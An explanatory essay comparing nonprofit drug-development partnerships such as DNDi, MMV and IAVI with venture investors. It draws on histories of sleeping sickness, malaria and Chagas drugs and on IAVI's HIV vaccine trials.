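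DNDi does not count low expected sales against a drug, and it says it drops projects only for scientific reasons, never for financial or marketing ones. But cost must affect some decisions, because DNDi's target product profiles include a price and its budget cannot cover every promising compound.

A project can also leave the portfolio because another organisation is better placed to run it. DNDi passed its malaria work to MMV in 2015. When a drug succeeds, an industrial partner usually takes over manufacture, registration and distribution, while DNDi or MMV continues to help introduce the drug.

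Venture investors have more power over the companies they fund. They usually buy shares that come with at least one board seat and a veto over major decisions, such as a sale of the company. They also invest in rounds, so a young biotech company might raise enough for animal tests and then have to persuade investors to pay for a Phase I trial. If the results are poor, the board can replace the chief executive or close the company, and investors can refuse to fund the next round.

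| | Venture investor | Partnership |
|---|---|---|
| What it holds | Shares in the company | Contract rights to a compound for certain diseases |
| How it releases money | In funding rounds, usually at a new share price | In stages, as a project meets its milestones |
| Can it replace the company's managers? | Often, through the board | No |
| Who can stop the project? | The company's board, or investors who refuse more money | At DNDi, its board, on the scientific committee's advice |
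| What happens if the company gives up? | The company may sell the patents or leave them unused | The partnership can continue with another company |

A partnership can stop paying for a failing project, but it cannot dismiss a drug company's research director or force the company to give the project its best chemists. It has an advantage over a venture investor when a company abandons a good project for business reasons. The investor might find no buyer for the patents, while DNDi or MMV can take the compound to another partner.

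Venture investors risk their own money when they judge the evidence, though they may still back a weak project if they expect to sell their shares before it fails. A partnership's scientific advisers have no shares to sell, but they also lose nothing if they let a poor project continue. Fairlamb and colleagues reviewed MMV and recommended paying its advisers because the work took so much of their time. Nobody seems to have established which system ends bad projects sooner, and Navarro lists the effect of governance on partnerships' decisions as a research gap.

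Donors have less direct control than investors. A donor without a seat on the board cannot vote out managers it distrusts. It can refuse the next grant, but unless it has tied its money to particular projects, the cut may hurt good projects as much as bad ones. Six donors jointly commissioned the 2005 review of MMV, and the reviewers' main advice was to provide more money, more steadily.

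## Project histories from DNDi and MMV

The histories of a few well-documented drugs show that a partnership can produce an approved drug, and where the work went well or badly. We cannot estimate from them how often partnerships succeed, because organisations publicise their successes more than their failures. The histories also rarely reveal whether somebody else would have developed the same drug, although some contain clues.

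### Fexinidazole for sleeping sickness

Tsetse flies transmit the parasite that causes sleeping sickness. In the first stage, the parasite lives in the blood and lymph and causes fever and headaches. In the second, it invades the brain, causing confusion and disturbed sleep, and almost all patients die without treatment. Most patients have the gambiense form, found in West and Central Africa. The rarer rhodesiense form, found in eastern Africa, progresses faster.

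For decades the most widely available drug for the second stage of sleeping sickness was melarsoprol, an arsenic compound that killed about one patient in twenty. A safer drug, eflornithine, required 56 infusions over two weeks. In 2009 DNDi and its partners reduced this to 14 infusions by adding tablets of an old drug, nifurtimox. The combination, called NECT, still required a hospital, trained staff and a lumbar puncture to check whether the parasite had reached the brain.

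DNDi also wanted a pill, and *Fexinidazole for Human African Trypanosomiasis, the Fruit of a Successful Public-Private Partnership* (Bernhard, Kaiser and colleagues, 2022) describes the search. Its authors work at the Swiss Tropical and Public Health Institute, which did the screening and later monitored the trials. DNDi collected more than 800 nitroimidazole compounds from companies, universities and retired chemists. In the laboratory, 80 acted against the parasite, and 35 of those were at least 100 times more toxic to the parasite than to rat cells. Eight cured mice with an early infection, but only four cured mice whose brains were infected.

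The team chose fexinidazole, which the German company Hoechst, now part of Sanofi, had taken into preclinical development. It was acceptable on every measure, though not the best of the group on any.

Companies had lost interest in nitroimidazoles because the whole class fails the Ames test, a standard check on whether a chemical damages DNA. The bacteria used in the test have an enzyme that turns nitroimidazoles into reactive substances. The parasite has a similar enzyme, which is why the drugs kill it, but animals lack one. Fexinidazole caused no mutations in bacteria without the enzyme or in mammalian cells, which cleared the way for human trials.

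In 1983, two researchers cured 80% of infected mice with fexinidazole. The drug then went unused for over twenty years, which suggests that no company was about to develop it. But a public-private consortium separate from DNDi began testing another pill, DB289, in patients in 2001, and abandoned it after kidney damage appeared late in development, in 2008. If DB289 had worked, patients with early disease would have had a pill without DNDi.

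Human trials of fexinidazole began in 2009, and the main trial started in 2012 at nine hospitals in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and one in the Central African Republic. In the main trial, 394 patients with second-stage disease received either fexinidazole tablets or NECT for ten days. It was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin. Two smaller studies covered adults at an earlier stage of the disease and children aged 6 to 15.

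The disease was already so rare that health workers had to screen over two million people to find the 749 patients in the three studies. Before the trials, the partners had to renovate hospitals and install solar panels, satellite dishes and laboratory equipment. Power cuts interfered with the electronic records, so the later studies used paper. Seventeen monitors spent more than 2,600 days at the hospitals checking the work.

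After 18 months, treatment had succeeded in 91.2% of the patients on fexinidazole and 97.6% of those on NECT, according to *2018 in review*, a survey of tropical medicine. The WHO considered fexinidazole's lower success rate acceptable. The argument for accepting it is that fexinidazole is a pill and can therefore reach more people. On these figures, it would cure as many patients as NECT if it reached 7% more of them (97.6 ÷ 91.2 = 1.07), and doctors can still give NECT to anyone who relapses. The trial could not test this argument, because everyone in it had already reached a hospital.

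The European Medicines Agency (EMA) endorsed fexinidazole in November 2018. In 2019 the WHO recommended it for first-stage and non-severe second-stage disease, so patients with severe brain infection still needed NECT. The FDA approved it in 2021 and awarded a priority review voucher. In 2023 the EMA extended its endorsement to the rhodesiense form of the disease. Sanofi donates the tablets, and the WHO distributes them to national programmes.

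A later study, *Effectiveness and safety of fexinidazole for gambiense human African trypanosomiasis*, included people the earlier trials had left out, such as breastfeeding women. Some patients took the tablets at home with a caregiver's help. This is closer to ordinary use, where a ten-day course is harder to supervise than in a hospital.

### Acoziborole, the single-dose successor

Acoziborole took longer, partly because DNDi had to develop the molecule as well as test it. In 2009 the partners found a promising compound in the collection of Anacor, a small Californian company working on boron-containing drugs called benzoxaboroles. DNDi hired the American company Scynexis to make and test variants of it. According to *New Drugs for Human African Trypanosomiasis*, the chemists needed a molecule that would enter the brain and stay there at a high enough level for long enough to kill the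 parasites.

In healthy volunteers, the body took about 17 days to clear half a dose of acoziborole, according to *The pipeline for drugs for control and elimination of neglected tropical diseases*. Because the drug stays in the body so long, a single dose of three tablets can cure sleeping sickness, but a patient who reacts badly cannot get rid of it quickly.

*Efficacy and safety of acoziborole in patients with human African trypanosomiasis* (Betu Kumeso, Mutombo Kalonji and colleagues, 2023) reports the main trial. Between October 2016 and March 2019, ten hospitals in the DRC and Guinea gave acoziborole to 208 patients aged 15 or over. The trial had no comparison group, a design the EMA had advised because patients were so scarce. The researchers set the trial's size by how many people they could hope to enrol in two years.

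Treatment succeeded in 159 of the 167 patients with late-stage disease (95.2%) and in all 41 other patients. Patients who died of any cause or missed the follow-up counted as treatment failures. Excluding five such cases raises the late-stage success rate to 98.1%. Four people died during the study, but the investigators attributed none of the deaths to the drug.

For comparison, the researchers pooled data from earlier trials of NECT, which had succeeded in 354 of 376 patients (94%). This does not establish that acoziborole is better, because NECT had a higher success rate in the fexinidazole trial, and patients in different trials may differ in ways that affect the results. The uncertainty range for acoziborole's 95.2% success rate is 91.2% to 97.7%, so it could be slightly better or slightly worse than NECT. The trial does show that three tablets, taken once, work about as well as a week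 of infusions.

Rare side effects are harder to rule out. If none of 208 patients has a particular side effect, its true frequency could still be as high as about 1.4% (a common rule of thumb is to divide 3 by the number of patients). Doctors would accept such a risk to treat a disease that kills almost everyone it infects. But health officials would also like to give acoziborole to people who test positive for antibodies but have no visible parasites in their blood, and many of these people are not infected.

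A WHO advisory group therefore recommended a placebo-controlled trial in this population, with 900 people receiving acoziborole and 300 receiving placebo. With 900 people on the drug, the same rule lowers the limit to 0.3%. Another study, which started in the DRC in 2024, tests a "screen-and-treat" approach that does not require complex laboratory tests or hospital observation.

The EMA gave acoziborole a positive opinion in February 2026, more than five years after the last patients were due for their final visit. According to EMA's *New single-dose oral treatment for human African trypanosomiasis (sleeping sickness)*, the opinion covers both stages of the disease, including severe second-stage disease, in people aged at least 12 who weigh at least 40 kg. People who have existing heart rhythm problems or take certain HIV medicines must not take the drug. The company must also study the drug's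 safety in ordinary use for three months after treatment.

In June 2026 the DRC became the first country to approve acoziborole, according to the European research funder Global Health EDCTP3. The approval came 17 years after the discovery of the first compound, longer than the six to fifteen years DNDi allows for a new drug. Sanofi, which holds the marketing authorisation, has agreed to donate the tablets to the WHO, and patients will pay nothing.

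Africa reported about 600 gambiense cases in 2024, including 330 in the DRC, compared with nearly 40,000 a year across the continent in the late 1990s. Treating 600 patients a year at three tablets each takes 1,800 tablets, though screen-and-treat campaigns would need more. Even a nonprofit manufacturer might not find it worthwhile to run a production line for so few tablets.

Use of the drug was just beginning in late 2026. Radio Okapi's *150 prestataires de santé formés au déploiement d'un nouveau traitement* (2026) reports that 150 health workers from the Congolese provinces of Kwilu and Maï-Ndombe finished their training on 22 November. Other countries still have to authorise imports of the drug or register it.

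Young children are also still waiting for acoziborole. Those under six or below 20 kg need infusions and lumbar punctures. A trial of the drug in children finished recruiting in March 2025 with 35 patients, according to DNDi's *Sleeping sickness* (2026). The EMA has not endorsed acoziborole for the rhodesiense form either. Kaiser (2026), in *Winning the endgame against sleeping sickness*, found that it killed several rhodesiense strains in the laboratory, including one resistant to other drugs, and expects it to work equally well in patients, though nobody has yet shown this.

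### Artemether-lumefantrine for children

MMV's best-known early product was a new form of artemether-lumefantrine, an existing malaria treatment that Novartis sells as Coartem. The treatment combines a fast-acting drug from the artemisinin family with a slower one that kills the remaining parasites. Chinese scientists devised the combination, and Novartis brought it to market in the late 1990s as a bitter tablet for adults. But most people who die of malaria are small children. Parents and nurses had to crush the tablets, and children often spat them out.

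Novartis and MMV developed a sweet, cherry-flavoured tablet that dissolves in a little water. In the main trial, reported in 2008, Abdulla and colleagues gave 899 children in five African countries either the new tablet or crushed ordinary ones. After 28 days the cure rates were 97.8% for the new tablet and 98.5% for the crushed ones, so the two worked equally well. The new tablet was meant to help at home, where no trial staff make sure that a child swallows the whole dose. Novartis launched it in 2009 as Coartem Dispersible.

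Such details can determine whether a child gets the full dose. Mimi Darko, head of the African Medicines Agency, told Health Policy Watch about another dispersible children's tablet that reached its final trials before anyone found out that parents were supposed to dissolve it in apple juice. Families in remote areas may struggle to find even clean water.

The dispersible tablet was for children who weighed at least 5 kg. Doctors treated smaller babies with doses meant for older children, although newborns process drugs differently and can easily be overdosed. Novartis and MMV made a version for babies weighing 2 to 5 kg, Coartem Baby, with a different ratio of the two ingredients. The Swiss regulator approved it in July 2025, after a review in which eight African countries took part.

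The WHO prequalified Coartem Baby in spring 2026, which allows international agencies to buy it for national programmes. It is the first form of the drug designed for accurate dosing in infants (Pkhakadze, 2026, *Takeaway*). Until then, the smallest babies had no malaria medicine designed for them, although older children had had one for 17 years.

These products provide less evidence than fexinidazole about what would have happened without a partnership. Novartis already owned Coartem, knew how to make it and supplied it to poor countries largely without profit, so it might have made a children's version alone, though perhaps later. MMV shared the cost and the work, and its interest in infants gave Novartis a reason to serve a group that brings in almost no revenue.

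### Ganaplacide-lumefantrine

The need for a new molecule became urgent when malaria parasites in Africa began to resist artemisinin. Mutations in the parasite's kelch13 gene make the drug act more slowly, which leaves more parasites for the partner drug to kill, and they may eventually become resistant to that drug too. In parts of Southeast Asia, some artemisinin combinations were failing in half of patients by the mid-2010s. Studies estimate that 40 to 50% of the parasites in Rwanda now carry a kelch13 mutation.

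Novartis and MMV developed GanLum in response to artemisinin resistance. It combines ganaplacide, a new chemical entity, with a form of lumefantrine that patients can take once a day instead of twice. Ganaplacide disrupts the movement of proteins inside the parasite. No existing malaria drug works this way, so resistance to artemisinin should not protect the parasite against ganaplacide. The first results in patients, from Thailand and Vietnam, came out in 2016.

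The Phase III trial, called KALUMA, compared GanLum with Coartem in 1,688 adults and children at 34 sites in 12 African countries. In November 2025 Novartis announced that GanLum had cured 97.4% of patients and Coartem 94.0%. Among patients who completed the trial as planned, the cure rates were 99.2% and 96.7%. These rates exclude people who caught malaria again from a new mosquito bite, which researchers can recognise by comparing the parasites' genes before and after treatment.

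The trial tested whether GanLum was at least as good as Coartem, and GanLum met that standard. The small difference in cure rates matters less than whether GanLum will keep working as resistance spreads. Coartem still cured most patients in the trial, so much of GanLum's value is in having a replacement ready before the current drugs fail. GanLum does not fully meet MMV's goal of a single-dose cure, because patients have to take it for three days.

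According to Health Policy Watch, Novartis had not applied for approval as of June 2026 but could do so that year, and a decision could come from the second half of 2027. Fitchet, MMV's chief executive, says that getting a drug from first approval to patients can take six to eight years if the steps are done one after another. To shorten the wait, the WHO has agreed to work on prequalification and guidelines for GanLum at the same time.

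### A malaria drug that caused anaemia

Chlorproguanil-dapsone-artesunate (CDA) failed after reaching Phase III. The British company GlaxoSmithKline developed it with MMV and a WHO research programme. CDA added artesunate, a relative of artemether, to Lapdap, a cheap combination of two older drugs that GlaxoSmithKline already sold in Africa. The partners hoped for an affordable alternative to Coartem, and they added artesunate to slow resistance.

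The danger came from dapsone, an old leprosy drug. It can destroy red blood cells in people who have too little of the enzyme G6PD. This deficiency is common in parts of Africa because it gives some protection against malaria, and few rural clinics could test for it. Doctors knew about this side effect before the trials, but they did not know whether a three-day course would seriously harm children already anaemic from malaria.

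Two large trials in Africa tested CDA. One compared it with Coartem in nearly 1,400 children and adolescents (Premji et al., 2009). CDA cured about 94% of the patients who took it and Coartem 97%, which was close enough for CDA to pass the test of efficacy. But haemoglobin, the substance in red blood cells that carries oxygen, fell sharply in many patients with the enzyme deficiency who took CDA, and some needed blood transfusions.

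In February 2008 GlaxoSmithKline and MMV ended the project after years of work, and GlaxoSmithKline also withdrew Lapdap, which was already on sale. The failure came late because smaller trials would have included few people with the deficiency. The harm became clear only when researchers measured haemoglobin in hundreds of patients and compared them with a group on another drug. Nobody had collected such evidence before Lapdap reached the market.

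The same enzyme deficiency affected a later MMV project that succeeded. MMV and GlaxoSmithKline developed tafenoquine to prevent relapses of vivax malaria, a form that hides in the liver. A single dose replaces a 14-day course of tablets. Tafenoquine can destroy red blood cells in people without enough G6PD, so patients have to take an enzyme test first, which makes the drug harder to use in remote clinics. Its benefits justified the test, whereas CDA had to compete with Coartem, which needed none.

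### Artefenomel and the single-dose cure

Artefenomel came from a long effort to make a synthetic substitute for artemisinin, which manufacturers extract from a plant. With money from MMV, chemists in the United States, Switzerland and Australia first produced arterolane. MMV ended its support in 2007, after the drug reached lower levels than expected in the blood of malaria patients. The Indian company Ranbaxy continued development, combined arterolane with another drug and launched the combination in India in 2012.

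This case suggests that a partnership's decisions are an imperfect guide to a drug's worth. MMV may still have been right, since it wanted a drug clearly better than Coartem, and Ranbaxy's combination takes three days, as Coartem does. But the case shows that a commercial company will sometimes finish a malaria drug that a nonprofit has dropped, at least when the company has a home market for it.

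The same chemists then designed artefenomel to stay in the body longer. MMV and Sanofi hoped to pair it with another long-acting drug to cure malaria in one dose. A single dose would have solved a problem with three-day treatments, which many patients stop taking when they start to feel better.

Macintyre and colleagues (2017) tested artefenomel with an older drug, piperaquine, in more than 400 patients in Africa and Vietnam. The partners wanted a cure rate above 95%, but the rates for the three dose combinations were roughly 70 to 80% after 28 days. Patients also had to drink the medicine as a suspension, and vomiting was a problem in young children. A second combination, with Sanofi's drug ferroquine, also missed the target, and the partners gave up on artefenomel as a single-dose cure.

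The partners detected this failure in Phase II, before paying for a large Phase III trial. Artefenomel did kill parasites, and it might have been a usable drug if given in several doses. But a three-day treatment would have offered patients little they did not already have. The partners' target product profile called for a single dose, which made the decision to stop easier. MMV now has another single-dose candidate in mid-stage trials.

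### Setbacks in Chagas disease

DNDi has spent two decades looking for new Chagas drugs and has not yet delivered one. The parasite can live in the heart and gut for decades, and around a third of infected people eventually develop life-threatening complications. The existing drugs, benznidazole and nifurtimox, can cause severe side effects and are unsuitable for women who are or may become pregnant.

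DNDi's first major hope was E1224, an antifungal drug from the Japanese company Eisai. It stops fungi and the Chagas parasite from making a substance they need for their cell membranes. In a Phase II trial reported in 2018, Torrico and colleagues compared three regimens of E1224 with benznidazole and a placebo in 231 adults in Bolivia. They tested the patients' blood for the parasite's DNA during treatment and for a year afterwards.

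E1224 cleared the parasite from most patients' blood, but the parasite then came back. After a year, only 29% of patients on the highest dose were still free of detectable parasites, compared with 82% on benznidazole and 9% on placebo. The other two E1224 regimens did no better than placebo. If the trial had measured results only at the end of treatment, DNDi might have taken an ineffective drug into Phase III.

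The problem was probably the type of drug. A Spanish trial of posaconazole, another antifungal that works in the same way, also found that the parasites returned. DNDi's own trial was still of some use, because benznidazole had done better than many doctors expected, and DNDi went on to test shorter courses of it that might cause fewer side effects.

Fexinidazole was the second disappointment. It had killed the Chagas parasite in the laboratory, and DNDi already knew a good deal about its safety. But Chagas patients took it for up to eight weeks, compared with ten days for sleeping sickness. DNDi stopped enrolling patients in a Bolivian trial after 47 had joined, because several had developed low white blood cell counts. Bernhard and colleagues also report signs of liver damage during long treatment. A later trial of shorter, lower-dose regimens in Spain did not keep patients free of the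 parasite, and DNDi ended its work on fexinidazole for Chagas disease.

The same molecule succeeded against one disease and failed against another, at least partly because the two required different doses. Reusing a drug saves the cost of early chemistry, but the drug still needs new safety trials.

Chagas disease also lacks a good test of cure. Antibodies can persist for years after the parasite has gone, and a blood sample may contain no parasite DNA even when some parasites survive in the heart. Researchers therefore need long trials to find out whether a drug has worked, and regulators have less evidence for judging the results. DNDi is working with the company InfYnity Biomarkers on a better test, called MultiCruzi.

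DNDi's report on 2025, *Innovation is hope* (2026), describes two newer drug candidates for Chagas disease. Novartis is testing LXE408 in people with chronic Chagas disease, after completing Phase II trials of it against leishmaniasis with DNDi. AN2-502998 is a boron-containing drug from the same chemical family as acoziborole. It cleared the parasite in preclinical tests and caused no serious concern in healthy volunteers, and DNDi and AN2 Therapeutics planned to start a Phase II trial in late 2026. Encouraging early results in Chagas disease deserve some caution, given what happened with E1224.

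### How many treatments

DNDi says it has delivered 17 treatments since 2003. Its count was 13 in December 2025, and acoziborole and three regimens for leishmaniasis brought it to 17 in 2026. DNDi's list consists of:

| Type | Number | Treatments |
|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 4 treatments, 3 molecules | Fexinidazole (counted once for each form of sleeping sickness), acoziborole, ravidasvir for hepatitis C |
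| Existing drugs for leishmaniasis | 7 | New combinations and regimens for different regions, for patients who also have HIV, and for a skin disease that can follow leishmaniasis |
| Existing drugs for other diseases | 6 | Two malaria combinations, NECT, children's benznidazole, and two HIV treatments for children |

"Treatment" covers very different achievements here. One leishmaniasis entry is a recommendation that Latin American doctors use an existing drug, liposomal amphotericin B, instead of older and more toxic ones. That may help patients as much as a new pill would, but it requires far less chemistry. A count that treats it as equal to acoziborole is a poor measure of how well DNDi develops new drugs.

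DNDi's three new molecules also came to it at different stages of development. Hoechst had made fexinidazole decades earlier. Ravidasvir came from Presidio, ready for Phase III. Malaysia approved it in 2021, priced at $300 to $500 for a 12-week course with its partner drug, and Thailand approved it in early 2026. Only acoziborole came from DNDi's own programme to improve a promising compound. DNDi aims to reach 25 treatments by 2028. That would take eight more in two years, most of which would have to come from existing drugs.

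MMV counts 19 medicines, most of them combinations or new forms of older drugs, such as the two children's versions of Coartem. Tafenoquine is the clearest example of a new chemical entity, although US Army scientists first made the molecule in the 1970s. Pyronaridine, half of a combination that the EMA endorsed in 2012, is a borderline case because it was new to European regulators but Chinese doctors had used it since the 1980s. If regulators approve GanLum, it will add an unambiguously new molecule, ganaplacide.

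## IAVI and three decades without a licensed HIV vaccine

IAVI has worked on an HIV vaccine since 1996 and has never brought one to market. DNDi and MMV often started from molecules that others had left unfinished, but nobody yet knows how to make a vaccine that reliably protects people from HIV. IAVI's history therefore shows how a partnership performs when the science is unsolved.

The people who met in Bellagio in 1994 mainly wanted someone to coordinate other people's work. According to So and colleagues, the plan was to find gaps in the research, raise money to fill them, and involve both companies and governments. A small secretariat might have finished this in a decade if an existing vaccine candidate had worked. None did, and IAVI gradually became a vaccine developer itself. It now runs its own clinical trials and has offices in New York and Nairobi, as well as a Neutralizing Antibody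 Center at Scripps Research in California.

### Why HIV resists vaccines

Many vaccines imitate an infection that most people recover from. Researchers have no such model for HIV, because the immune system almost never clears the virus. HIV also inserts its genes into the DNA of human cells soon after infection, so a vaccine has to stop it very early.

Antibodies could stop HIV by attaching to the envelope protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. But the immune system concentrates on the most conspicuous parts of this protein, and these differ from strain to strain, according to aidsmap's *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (2026). An antibody against them therefore works on few other strains. Other parts hardly vary, because the virus needs them to function, but sugar molecules cover many of them.

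Some people with HIV eventually make broadly neutralising antibodies, which block many strains. *Engineering Antibody Evolution* (Bull and Burnett, 2026) explains why this is uncommon and usually takes years. The immune cells that could produce such antibodies are often rare, and they bind to HIV only weakly until they have mutated many times. Some also have features common in cells that attack the body's own tissue, so the immune system tends to suppress them. A vaccine would have to induce these antibodies in healthy people, without the years of infection that usually precede them.

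### Failures in large trials

So far, only one HIV vaccine has shown a statistically significant benefit in a large trial, and later research has not confirmed it. In that trial, RV144, the US Army and the Thai government tested a two-part vaccine on about 16,000 people in Thailand. In 2009 they reported 31% fewer infections in the vaccine group. Researchers then tested almost the same vaccine in South Africa, with a different adjuvant (an ingredient that strengthens the immune response), but stopped the trial in 2020 because the vaccine was not working.

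Companies have also failed to produce a licensed HIV vaccine. VaxGen, an investor-backed California company, ran the first two large trials and reported in 2003 that its vaccines had not prevented infection. Merck stopped a trial of about 3,000 people in 2007, and a later analysis found more infections among some groups of vaccinated men than among similar men given a placebo. Johnson & Johnson ended two large trials, in 2021 and 2023, for lack of efficacy. Public funders supported the Merck and Johnson & Johnson trials, so VaxGen is the best example of a commercial attempt.

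These failures make it hard to blame IAVI's lack of a vaccine on its nonprofit form. But the companies abandoned their candidates after clear results, while IAVI's donors kept paying for new approaches. That patience is an advantage if the problem can be solved in forty years, but if it can't, donors have no share price to watch for signs of failure.

### Germline targeting

IAVI's main approach is now germline targeting, which tries to guide the immune system towards broadly neutralising antibodies. The name refers to the antibody genes that people inherit, before their immune cells mutate them. The vaccine acts on B cells, the immune cells that make antibodies, in four steps:

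1. The first injection, called the prime, contains an engineered piece of the HIV envelope. It activates rare B cells that could later produce broadly neutralising antibodies. The natural envelope usually binds to these cells too weakly to activate them.
2. The activated cells multiply in the lymph nodes, and their antibody genes mutate. Cells whose antibodies bind more tightly to the vaccine are more likely to survive.
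3. Booster injections contain different pieces, each more like the real envelope than the last. They favour cells whose mutations also help them bind to HIV.
4. The final injections contain natural forms of the envelope from several strains. They should broaden the response and produce long-lived cells that release the antibodies into the blood.

The boosters have to change because the prime does not look enough like the virus. *Heterologous prime-boost vaccination drives early maturation of HIV broadly neutralizing antibody precursors* describes the mouse experiments researchers used to develop the first booster before testing it in people.

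### Three trials in people

Three of IAVI's trials of this approach targeted B cells that could produce antibodies like VRC01, which attaches to the part of HIV that binds to human cells. The first, G001, used a protein vaccine. G002 and G003 used mRNA, which gives the body's cells instructions for making the protein and lets researchers produce new versions faster. The figures for G001 come from *Nanotechnology-Enabled Vaccines for Malaria, Tuberculosis, HIV, and Dengue*, and those for G002 and G003 come from *Vaccination with mRNA-encoded nanoparticles drives early maturation of HIV bnAb precursors* (Willis, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2025).

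| Trial | Participants | Design | Developed the target B cells | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G001 | 48 healthy US adults, of whom 36 received the vaccine | Randomised, double-blind, with placebo; two priming doses | 97% of those vaccinated | Mostly mild or moderate |
| G002 | 60 healthy US adults | Randomised to four combinations of prime and booster; no placebo | 49 of the 52 who received the prime | Itching or hives in 11 of 60 |
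| G003 | 18 adults in Rwanda and South Africa | One group; two priming doses; no placebo | 17 of 18 | Itching in 2 of 18 |

The four people in G002 and G003 who did not respond all lacked certain variants of an antibody gene. G003 was important because the frequency of these variants may differ in Africa, which has the most new HIV infections. Its result is encouraging, but 18 people are too few to represent the whole continent.

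G002 also tested the first booster, which worked best after a single priming dose. A second priming dose made the response worse, probably because antibodies already in the blood interfered. From the group that received one dose of each, the researchers selected the antibodies with the most useful mutations and tested them in the laboratory against HIV strains from which they had removed a sugar molecule that normally shields the target. Of the selected antibodies from the last blood samples, 66% neutralised more than one of these altered strains. None neutralised viruses that still had the sugar, and the participants' blood serum did not neutralise even the altered ones. G002 therefore showed that a booster can steer the response in the right direction, but not that anyone was protected.

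Six people in G002 (10%) had skin reactions that lasted at least six weeks, either hives or welts wherever something pressed on the skin. In earlier trials of Moderna's mRNA vaccines with the same fatty coating, about one recipient in 2,000 had hives or swelling for that long. All the reactions in G002 eventually cleared up, and their cause is unknown. The researchers told participants about the problem while the trial was running, which may have led more people to report symptoms. Still, millions of healthy people would need to take an HIV vaccine, and few would accept a one-in-ten risk of weeks of hives. Nobody in G003 had hives, but with only 18 participants the true rate could be around 15%.

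*Precise targeting of human HIV broadly neutralizing antibody precursors* describes another trial, IAVI C101, which tested a different priming protein at two doses against a placebo. This protein also produced the desired B cells, according to Abboud (2025) in *HIV vaccine research funding faces an uncertain future*, which IAVI published, so the first step works with more than one design.

### Broadly neutralising antibodies in monkeys

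In 2026 researchers completed the sequence in macaques. IAVI's *Vaccination induces HIV bnAbs in primates, bolstering germline-targeting strategy* (2026) reports that more than half the animals developed families of B cells that make broadly neutralising antibodies. These antibodies attach to a different part of the envelope from the one targeted in G001, G002 and G003. In the animal with the strongest response, antibodies in the blood reached a level that researchers would expect to be protective.

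Bull and Burnett, who were not involved in the work, describe it and two similar studies by other teams as a turning point, but they also report less encouraging results. In the study IAVI took part in, 44% of the animals neutralised the strain the vaccine was based on, and just over a quarter neutralised half of a wider set of strains. The animals needed more than five boosters over about two years, which would be impractical in many places where HIV is most common, though another team needed only 36 weeks. Humans also have different antibody genes from macaques, so the later steps may not work as well in people. IAVI is now running a human trial, G004, of the priming vaccine used in the study it took part in.

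Even if G004 succeeds, the next large HIV vaccine trial is probably at least five years away, according to Gray (2026). It will also be harder to run, because other ways of preventing HIV now work very well. One is lenacapavir, a Gilead drug injected twice a year. In a 2024 trial in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 young women who received it became infected. Researchers can hardly withhold such protection from volunteers, and if few volunteers become infected, a vaccine trial has to be much larger to show any benefit.

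### How a donor could judge IAVI

The case for calling IAVI a failure is that donors paid for a vaccine and thirty years later there isn't one. IAVI can always point to new knowledge, whether or not it leads to a product, so donors who accept knowledge as success may never find a reason to stop funding it. Partnerships also seldom publish evaluations of their progress, according to So and colleagues. Much of the optimism about germline targeting comes from people whose work depends on its funding. IAVI's chief executive, Mark Feinberg, told Abboud that a vaccine was closer than ever, which may be true even if a vaccine is still far away.

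IAVI's defenders can point to several results that are useful even without a vaccine. Walker and colleagues (2009), for example, found two powerful broadly neutralising antibodies in an IAVI-sponsored search of blood samples from about 1,800 people with HIV. The antibodies revealed a weak point on the virus that vaccine designers still target. Knowledge, technology and published trial data also count as fair returns on public money, according to So and colleagues.

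IAVI's work has also helped build African laboratories and trial sites. In the G003 trial, clinics in Rwanda and South Africa enrolled the volunteers, and a laboratory in Nairobi measured their antibodies. Its results agreed well with those of a similar test at Duke University. The US-funded ADVANCE programme, which IAVI ran until the US government ended it in 2025, supported work of this kind. In *Picking up the pieces* (Dumiak and Abboud, 2025), the South African vaccine researcher Glenda Gray says such programmes let African scientists set the research agenda. A laboratory with trained staff can also work on other diseases, but it needs continued funding to keep them.

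The broadest claim is that HIV research helped other vaccines. Dennis Burton of Scripps Research, who leads a group of HIV vaccine researchers, told Abboud that this research was a major reason COVID-19 vaccines came so quickly, and it also contributed to vaccines against the respiratory virus RSV. This is a good argument for funding HIV vaccine research but a weaker one for funding IAVI, because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) provided 81% of the world's spending on HIV vaccine research in 2022.

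A donor deciding whether to keep funding IAVI has to weigh future costs against future benefits. Suppose IAVI needed another $1 billion, and a successful vaccine would be worth $50 billion in better health and lower treatment costs. The money would be worth spending if it raised the chance of success by at least two percentage points (1 ÷ 50). If drugs such as lenacapavir halved the value of a vaccine, it would have to raise the chance by four points. These figures are invented, but IAVI could be a good investment even if it will probably fail. Because the calculation depends on how much the money raises the chance of success, the donor also has to estimate how much IAVI adds to what others would do anyway. In 2025 the NIH decided to stop funding two large HIV vaccine consortia, one of them led by Burton, so IAVI's contribution may matter more than it used to.

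The donor can also agree on intermediate tests in advance, much as DNDi and MMV do with their target product profiles. Willis and colleagues named one such test, which was whether researchers could design a single booster that moved the response forward. If they could not, Willis and colleagues reasoned, a series of boosters would probably fail too. G002 passed that test. A harder test would be whether several boosters can make people's blood neutralise unaltered HIV. If repeated attempts failed, donors would have good reason to stop funding this approach, even if immunologists had learned a great deal from the experiments.

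### Tuberculosis, outbreaks and mission drift

IAVI's work now goes well beyond HIV. In 2018 it took over the tuberculosis vaccine projects of Aeras, another partnership, which was closing. It also develops vaccines against viruses that cause sudden outbreaks. As of April 2026, this programme covered Marburg, Sudan and Lassa viruses (IAVI, 2026).

Critics of nonprofits call this kind of expansion mission drift, a move away from an organisation's original purpose, often towards whatever donors will fund. The historian Rebecca Hodes told Dumiak and Abboud that scientists design projects to make them more fundable. Rogier Sanders, who develops HIV vaccines in Amsterdam, thought money had affected the speed of HIV research more than its direction. IAVI has a motive to expand, since an organisation with no product after thirty years is safer if it has several causes. New projects also take up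 managers' time, even when the money for them could never have gone to HIV.

The defence is that the new vaccines use skills and technology IAVI already has. Its outbreak vaccines are all based on a modified livestock virus called rVSV, which Merck also used for its licensed Ebola vaccine, Ervebo. Scientists replace the gene for the livestock virus's surface protein with one from the target virus, so much of what they learn about safety and manufacturing applies to the next vaccine. IAVI had earlier tried the same technology against HIV. Petro Terblanche, who runs the South African vaccine company Afrigen, told Dumiak and Abboud that a technology platform needs several products to sustain it.

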